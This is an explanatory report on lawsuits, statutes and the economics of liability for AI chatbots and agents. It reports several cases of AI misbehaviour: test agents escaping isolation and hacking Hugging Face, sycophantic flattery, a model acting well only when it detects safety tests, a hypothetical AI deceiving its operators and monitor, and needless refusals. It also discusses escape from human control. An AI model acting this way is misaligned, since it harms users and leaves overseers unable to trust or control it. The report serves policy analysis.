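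The claims about advertising are much stronger, and many have nothing to do with suicide or children. Florida describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnoses mechanical faults, and alleges that OpenAI never disclosed in them that ChatGPT can be wrong. It contrasts the advertisements with a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. Unlike a family, a state can sue over such advertising even if no error has hurt anybody.

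On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the attorney general argued OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. The June complaint had asked for much less, mainly an end to misleading statements, limits on collecting young children's data, and money.

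Florida must show that it is likely to win to get the injunction, so the ruling could offer a judge's first view of the case's merits. In November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as undecided.

### Eight more states

A group of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by mid-June, when the company told reporters it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

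They nevertheless filed separately, each in its own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said this let each state use its own consumer law, and Nebraska's attorney general wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Separate suits also give the states some leverage, because multidistrict litigation can't combine cases in the courts of nine states. Florida disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move that case to federal court. OpenAI may have to fight the same arguments nine times, and a single ruling against it would raise the price of settling the rest.

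#### What the states took from the Meta case

OpenAI faces the same main accusations as Meta: deceiving the public about safety, encouraging compulsive use, and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent.

The data claim has changed least. Florida alleges that ChatGPT starts collecting personal information as soon as a user begins typing, before the user has an account or has seen any terms, and that a child can open an account by entering a false birthday. States sued Meta in federal court under the children's privacy law, COPPA. Florida instead argues that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice under Florida law, which keeps the claim in state court. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reported that Nebraska is also using a newer state law on designing online services for children.

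The claim about compulsive use has changed more, because the states now blame sycophancy and imitated emotion instead of endless feeds. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states also make allegations that have no real equivalent in the Meta case. They complain about dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, damage to users' critical thinking, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of just answering questions.

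#### Iowa's claim about testing agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental agents in a computer environment it believed was isolated. An agent found a software vulnerability, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August letter, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Bird led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

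All eight October complaints raise concerns about such agents, and Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them. That count departs further from the social media cases than any allegation about sycophancy, because the alleged wrong took place inside OpenAI's research and the immediate victim was another AI company.

Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for unsafe AI testing. An August commentary by MLex (2026) reported that some observers hoped the law could curb such testing, while others saw a mismatch because the models weren't commercial products. The sceptics have the better argument about the test itself, since OpenAI wasn't selling Iowans anything by running it. But if OpenAI told customers that it tested its models safely, the July hack is good evidence that the statement was misleading. Idaho's allegation of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" will be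 much harder to prove.

#### What the states want, and OpenAI's reply

The states want penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI created a public nuisance, and want to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are safe. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the condition as OpenAI being able to demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for that, so someone would have to devise one if a judge granted the order. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

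OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, but ChatGPT has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users that many competing products lack. It offered to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. About the agents, it said a review of its "misaligned models" had found nothing close to the July incident.

Fortune noted that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A state can still collect penalties for deception that has ended, but it has less need for a court order to stop it. The states dispute that the new version is any safer. No court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of the nine suits against OpenAI.

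### The November suit over uncontrolled agents

In mid-November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the same California statute as one of the Raines' claims, but the groups object to what the models did by themselves, so their case doesn't depend on anybody having a harmful conversation. They want an injunction, not damages. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when that state sued Meta.

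The complaint begins with the July hack, in which hundreds of agents allegedly escaped. It then lists other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the developers don't understand their systems well enough to prevent more such incidents, and that the danger will grow as the models become more capable.

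By focusing on the models' actions, the groups avoid several problems that the families face. Breaking into a server isn't speech in any ordinary sense, and no other user supplied the content that caused the harm. The groups also don't need a judge to decide whether a model is a product, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful or unfair business practice.

But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association meet this requirement with staff time it had spent countering an insurer's policy, though time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The groups will probably try to show that uncontrolled agents diverted their resources in a similar way.

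They may also struggle to show that a developer broke the law. Hacking statutes generally punish people who intend to get in without permission, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The claim that the companies' practices are unfair avoids this difficulty, but a judge would have to weigh the value of frontier AI research against its risks. California judges can decline to decide unfair competition cases that depend on complex economic policy, and the five companies are likely to ask the judge to do so.

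The evidence also differs between the five companies. The named incidents in the complaint's introduction involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The introduction relies more on warnings from leaders and researchers in its case against the others, such as Elon Musk's remark that AI could cause "civilization destruction". Such statements are useful evidence that a company knew about a danger, but not that its current models have done anything unlawful.

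There are no reports of a ruling in the case or of a formal answer from the companies.

### Statutes on chatbot liability

Legislatures could settle some of these questions faster than appeal courts. The table shows the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Is AI a product? | Who can sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Introduced in September 2025, not known to have passed either chamber | Yes | Injured people and attorneys general |
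| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Doesn't decide | People injured by a violation |
| California's law on blaming an AI's autonomy | In force since January 2026 | Doesn't decide | Nobody, because it only removes a defence |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Doesn't decide | The attorney general |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes | Injured people |

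The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would help American plaintiffs the most. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people sue their developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). OpenAI could no longer defeat a claim under the act by calling ChatGPT a service. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and causation, and defendants could still raise a First Amendment defence, since Congress can't remove it by statute. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

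#### California and other states

California's companion chatbot law sets duties for operators without deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. They must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users in danger to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. A person injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

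A family could also use a breach of these duties as evidence of negligence, which would be easier than asking jurors to decide from scratch what a careful developer would do. But the law came into force after most of the deaths in the ChatGPT cases. Mathias Habib died after that, in April 2026, but he lived in Lebanon, and the law is aimed at companies that offer chatbots to users in California.

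OpenAI might also dispute that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. The definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The word "only" makes it difficult for OpenAI to rely on that exclusion, even though many people use ChatGPT just for work.

The second California law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI, for example, could argue that a particular ChatGPT reply was unforeseeable, but not that the company isn't liable because ChatGPT acted autonomously.

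A company hacked by an agent might benefit more from the law than a family would, because the obvious defence to the company's claim is that the agent acted on its own. The advocacy groups may not benefit at all, since the law concerns harm to the plaintiff and the agents didn't attack the groups.

New York requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. In August 2025, Illinois enacted a narrower law that bans the use of AI to provide therapy. Neither law settles whether an injured person can bring a product liability claim.

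#### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law could displace some of these statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, Bloomberg Government reported. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation that would override many of those laws but leave child safety laws in place.

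An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress isn't known to have passed a law overriding them since. When the October suits began, Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said that more than 150 AI bills were before Congress and that most hadn't had a committee vote.

The suits against OpenAI would also be harder for Congress to block than a chatbot statute, because they mostly rely on general laws about deception and negligence that existed long before ChatGPT. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states that "No law has an AI exemption." Congress could create one, but that would mean exempting AI companies from rules that apply to every other business.

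### The EU Product Liability Directive

American judges disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Models already on sale by then remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. A lawyer might argue that a major update to an old model puts a new product on the market.

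If a chatbot released in January 2027 worsened a Dutch teenager's depression, the teenager wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning. A maker also remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates, which is relevant to a product like GPT-4o that changed repeatedly after its release.

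The rules on evidence may help claimants even more. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. An American family has the full burden of proving causation, but it benefits from broad discovery, juries and punitive damages.

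But the directive doesn't remove the problem of ideas and expressions, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the printed newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its advice was wrong. A chatbot maker could cite that case against a claim over bad medical advice, much as American companies cite the mushroom guide. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the advice, and that the new directive covers software. The EU's courts would then have to decide whether the alleged defect was in the software or only in the information it produced.

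## Whether liability should lead developers to build safer models

The EU directive, like the American suits, determines who pays after an injury. Whether it makes products safer depends on how developers respond to the risk of having to pay.

### The economic argument

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because the precaution is cheaper than compensating the victims. Without liability, the company can leave the victims to bear the cost of the harm.

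Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and sank. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on the barge, he compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

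The Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared negligence with strict liability in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). In his basic model, both rules lead a company to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury it causes, so it considers those costs when deciding how much care to take. Under negligence, it pays only if its care falls below the standard a court sets, so it takes just enough care to meet that standard. Negligence therefore leads to the right amount of care only if the court can determine what that amount is.

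Under a negligence rule, a careful company also owes nothing for the injuries its product still causes, so it has no legal reason to consider them when deciding whether to offer a model to another 100 million people. Shavell adds that courts would find it hard to include research in a standard of care. A developer with the usual crisis detector would therefore have little legal reason to invent a better one.

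Strict product liability only partly fills these gaps, because the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and California's risk-benefit test compares costs and benefits much as Hand's formula does.

### When most victims never win

The argument assumes that injured people receive compensation. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot company is considering two safeguards. A better crisis detector would prevent 20 serious injuries a year, and staff who read long conversations would prevent another five. Each injury causes $1 million of harm, for which the company is strictly liable.

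| Per year | Crisis detector | Staff reading long chats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6 million | $8 million |
| Harm prevented | $20 million | $5 million |
| Damages avoided if every victim wins | $20 million | $5 million |
| Damages avoided if one victim in ten wins | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Damages avoided if one in ten wins ten times the harm | $20 million | $5 million |

If every victim wins, the company buys the detector but doesn't hire the staff, which is the right choice on these figures. If only one in ten wins, the detector saves the company $2 million in damages, so the company skips it and ends up $4 million better off. The victims then suffer $20 million of harm and recover $2 million, leaving $18 million uncompensated.

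Shavell's correction is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the company is held liable for a harm it caused. Here q is one in ten, so each successful plaintiff should receive $10 million: $1 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages. A much larger multiplier would lead to wasteful spending. If courts multiplied damages by 20, the company would hire the staff, spending $8 million to prevent $5 million of harm.

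Actual punitive damages don't follow this rule. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under American law, they depend instead on how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. The K.G.M. jury had to find malice, oppression or fraud before it could double Kaley's $3 million, and doubling makes up for injuries that go uncompensated only if half of the people the apps injured win their cases. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts could therefore fully make up for uncompensated injuries only if at least about one in ten injured people won.

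Nobody knows what proportion of the harm from chatbots their makers will pay for. Some families will never read the chats and so may not sue, and others will settle for less than the harm. But courts can also mistakenly make a company pay for harm it didn't cause. Thousands of ChatGPT's weekly American users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them, and jurors might blame OpenAI for some of those deaths. Shavell warns that if a polluting firm had to pay for every local case of cancer, including those it didn't cause, socially useful production might become unprofitable.

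### Which alignment failures courts can reach

An aligned model does what its developer intends and serves its users. If a developer wanted to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, a model that did so would follow its developer's wishes but still be misaligned, because it wouldn't serve its users. GPT-4o's April 2025 update met neither condition, because it flattered users, which OpenAI's own rules discouraged, and encouraged them to act impulsively.

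Severe sycophancy is one of the easiest alignment failures for courts to address. The victim is identifiable, and the chat log records what the model wrote and what the user had told it. A large developer can also afford to pay damages for one death. It can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by changing what it rewards in training, testing long conversations before a release, or restoring an earlier version.

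Mild sycophancy leaves users with no injury to sue over. If a chatbot makes a man a little surer that he is right in a quarrel with his wife, he may like it better for agreeing with him. Across hundreds of millions of users, such effects could do more total harm than the tragedies in the complaints. A state attorney general could still sue, but would have to prove that the company misled people or caused substantial injury.

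| Alignment failure | Who could sue | Main evidence | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that worsens a user's crisis | The user or the family | The chat log | Yes, if it is a large company |
| Mild flattery of millions of users | Perhaps a state | Many unremarkable chats | Yes |
| Deception of the developer's safety testers | Nobody, until it causes an injury | Internal test records | Usually no damages to pay yet |
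| A rare catastrophe | Perhaps nobody | May not survive | No |

In the third case, which worries many AI safety researchers more than flattery does, a model behaves well whenever it detects a safety test, and the developer releases it because of the results. Nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, and the company may not know about the fault. If the fault later causes an ordinary injury, the victim can sue. But an essay in Noema points out that a more capable system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control, and the harm could then be far worse.

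Liability may not lead developers to prevent a catastrophe, because a defendant can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit. A developer with $5 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of $1 billion. But it can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on removing the risk.

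#### What jurors can see

Even when sycophancy is severe, lawsuits might improve the parts of a model's behaviour that look good in court more than the parts that keep people safe. In its *Raine* defence, OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A developer could easily train a model to recommend a hotline more often without changing anything else in the conversation. The transcript would look better to a jury, but the user might be in just as much danger.

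Needless refusals are a bigger concern because they rarely lead to lawsuits. If a chatbot turns away a grieving widow who then gets worse, her family probably won't know about the refusal, and a court would be unlikely to hold the company liable. Since harmful replies carry more legal risk, a developer that cared only about lawsuits might choose the more cautious of two chatbots even if its refusals led to more deaths than its caution prevented.

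The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the related concern that courts may judge the unfamiliar risks of an innovative product more harshly, even if the product is safer overall. If a therapy chatbot prevented ten suicides and contributed to one, the death would lead to a lawsuit, while the ten people it helped might never know they had been in danger. Courts could reduce this bias by admitting evidence about how the chatbot responds to all users in distress, not just the one who died.

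### Companies that cannot pay

A chatbot maker can run out of money long before it causes a catastrophe, as the case of Character Technologies shows. It filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

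The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It would have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits, although they may have made it harder to find new investors.

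The sale will raise little by the standards of these cases. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its models, at just over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Together the two bids would cover about nine awards the size of Kaley's if the company had no other debts. A judge still has to approve both sales, at a hearing due to start on 7 December.

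The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people with claims against the old company normally share the proceeds and can't pursue the buyer. That makes the app easier to sell, but the new owner doesn't pay for past harm. Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). The judge indicated that he would overrule the objections, though the final rules dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent.

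The bankruptcy is unlikely to hurt the founders much, since they had returned to Google in the $2.7 billion deal two years earlier. People who expect to be paid before any lawsuits are filed have less reason to fear them. One remedy Shavell lists is to hold another party liable if it had some control over the company that can't pay. Judge Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case could have led to Google being held liable in this way if the case hadn't settled.

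#### Insurance

Insurance could help with both problems, because an insurer can pay victims and press a company to be careful. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe a company's precautions charges a lower premium for a safer product, so the company has the same incentive as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer can't observe those precautions, full cover would remove the company's reason to be careful, so insurers usually leave part of the risk with the company.

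A language model is difficult to insure in this way. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but it would need a developer's test results to tell whether a new model flatters people in crisis, and the next update could make those results outdated. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI.

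The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on which company loses coverage. OpenAI can pay the damages for an individual death from its own funds, so losing its insurance would leave it with the full incentive to prevent further deaths. A start-up with few assets could not pay its victims, and no insurer would check its safeguards. Some states, including California, also forbid insurance against punitive damages.

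#### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, which makes lawsuits harder. The developer doesn't see the conversations, can't add a crisis detector to someone else's app and can't withdraw a dangerous version. A plaintiff would also have to show whether the original training or a later change caused the harm.

Character Technologies began post-training open-weight models to save money, instead of building its own. If an app built on an open-weight model injured someone in Florida, the model's publisher might escape liability, because Judge Conway accepted that a company doesn't become a component supplier just by making its technology public. The app's operator would then be the only defendant, and it might be unable to pay damages.

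### Weil's proposal for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, and would make companies pay for the risk earlier. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues for punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

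In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its operators and from the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

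The calculation is sensitive to the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If that chance was 0.02%, the punitive damages should be $200 million in total, not $2 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury at least makes it after seeing how the system failed. That is reasonable, but seeing the failure may also lead jurors to overestimate how close the system came to disaster.

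The $2 billion is also too little if most dangerous systems never produce a near miss. If only one in ten dangerous systems led to a successful suit, Shavell's multiplier would raise the punitive damages to $20 billion, which few developers could pay.

Existing law would not allow such awards. The participants Weil describes would receive 200 times their compensation, and current rules require malice or recklessness, a requirement he would drop. He thinks state courts could make these changes, but he prefers legislation because companies would then know the rules before anyone was hurt. In his longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes putting part of the participants' award into an AI safety fund.

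He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money. If insurers continue to exclude AI, this requirement would come close to a ban for all but the richest companies.

Most of the chatbot suits would not qualify as near misses. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil explained that punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A better suicide detector would do little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the definition better, because containing the agents more securely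 could also prevent a larger escape.

Weil also concedes that a company might eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the related catastrophe. A developer could block the small frauds that lead to lawsuits while leaving the model just as likely to deceive its overseers when more was at stake. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) also notes that liability does little to make companies share safety research that their rivals could use, that a foreign developer may have no American assets to seize, and that officials respond more to politics than to damages.

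### Liability or regulation

Regulation can take effect before anybody is hurt, and it doesn't depend on the developer having enough money to pay for a disaster. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

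OpenAI knows more about ChatGPT than any agency does and can afford to pay a bereaved family. Both facts favour liability for injuries like those in the current suits. The risk of a rare catastrophe favours regulation, because probably nobody could pay for the harm or sue over it. Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself, because regulators lack knowledge and companies sometimes escape paying.

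AI scholars mostly disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) considered what tort law could do before and after a regulatory system exists. According to Weil, they see tort law as a "gap-filler" until there is such a system, worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, and suggest the 1957 Price-Anderson Act as a possible model. That law limits what nuclear power companies owe after an accident and requires them to carry insurance up to the limit.

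Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Rules can make companies adopt known precautions, whereas strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. That advantage depends on companies expecting to pay damages. A developer that expects no near misses, or thinks it will be bankrupt anyway, has little reason to do the research.

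By 2026 Ramakrishnan had become more critical of tort liability, calling it "actively perverse" in some respects and stressing that society relies on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own systems. The ChatGPT suits suggest how lawsuits could discourage them from looking. Plaintiffs quote OpenAI's published admission about long conversations as evidence that it knew of a danger, and a cautious lawyer might have advised it to publish nothing. A company that doesn't know of a danger can still be liable if it should have known. But without research, it is harder for plaintiffs to prove what the company should have known, and harder still to prove the conscious disregard that can justify punitive damages.

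Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to investigate models and reduce their risks. If a developer had to run specified tests and disclose the results, it couldn't protect itself by avoiding the research. Plaintiffs could also use the results, so this kind of regulation would make lawsuits work better.

In an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen et al. found that making companies pay more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even if it reduces research. But when research is aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best outcome, and regulations limiting those risks can do better.

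RAND, an American research organization, has published several reports on the subject. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan co-wrote, explains to developers and policymakers what liability developers might face and how to reduce it. A later summary of an expert discussion, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), lists courts as one of six tools, alongside industry-specific rules and "safe harbors", which typically protect companies that follow approved practices. Evidence on which tools work best is still thin, so *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) had to rely on the judgement of 24 experts to try to identify the most promising ones.

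### Doubts about product liability

Some economists doubt that product liability is worth its cost even for ordinary goods. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that companies already have two other reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims of product accidents, with legal expenses averaging more than a dollar for each dollar a victim receives. They concluded that product liability is often unwarranted, especially for widely sold products where market forces and regulation are strong.

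The case for liability is stronger where market pressure and regulation are both weak, as they seem to be for chatbots. Customers won't leave a product over a danger they don't notice, and the market may even reward sycophancy, because people enjoy agreement. Users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release liked it. Regulation is also limited, although California and New York now require some safeguards. The case for liability is weaker for publicized deaths, which can drive parents and advertisers away even without a verdict.

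The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) disputed both the evidence and the way Polinsky and Shavell framed the question. They argued that product liability both sets incentives and gives injured people the right to hold the company that wronged them to account. A comparison of safety benefits with legal fees, in their view, leaves out that right.

This reply doesn't show that lawsuits make products safer, but if it is right, failing to do so isn't a decisive objection to them. If the Raines won after OpenAI had already fixed the fault, the verdict might do little for future users, and Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would imply that most of the legal expense was wasted. Goldberg and Zipursky could respond that Adam's parents were still entitled to hold OpenAI accountable for its conduct.

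## What companies changed after they were sued

Character Technologies and OpenAI each began announcing changes to their chatbots on the day a family first sued them, although no court had ordered any. A few changes altered how a model was trained, which can affect every reply it writes. Most either altered the product around the model, for example by adding alerts for parents, or changed only who could use it.

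| Date | Suits by then | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Training and product |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI gives teenagers a separate model | Training and product |
| September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI in August | ChatGPT gets parental controls and sends some distressed users to a different model | Product |
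| October 2025 | No new suit in the table's cases | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 for conversations about mental health | Training |
| November 2025 | Several more families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Access |
| January 2026 | Seven more people or families sue OpenAI in November | ChatGPT starts estimating users' ages | Product |
| January 2026 | New Mexico's case against Meta nears trial | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | Access |
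| February 2026 | A judge groups twelve ChatGPT cases | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Access |
| May 2026 | A woman sues over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT | ChatGPT gets Trusted Contact and notes about earlier signs of danger | Training and product |
| August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI in June | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Mostly product |

Character.AI made its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, the company stopped trying to make open-ended chat safe for minors and decided to ban them from it. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit them to two hours a day, then reduce the limit until the ban took effect by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

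OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off its memory. According to OpenAI's *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025) ("Introducing parental controls"), staff review signs of possible self-harm before the company alerts a parent. ChatGPT for Teens added more reminders and settings, but it isn't a separate model, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test by the American child safety group Common Sense Media.

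Most of these measures do little for adults, who make up most of the ChatGPT plaintiffs. Retraining the model can protect adults who never turn on an optional feature such as Trusted Contact.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis and how much the retrained GPT-5 had improved. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians.

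| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Satisfactory replies on an automated test, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

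With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Some users belong to more than one group. The rows on replies cover slightly broader topics than the headings, including other severe mental health symptoms and self-harm.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so a new model would usually score better on the same cases even if it were no better overall. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also didn't publish how often ChatGPT still gave unsatisfactory replies in real use, so a 65% fall could leave many or few.

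OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. These results also lack a starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 6% to 9%.

### Outside tests of newer models

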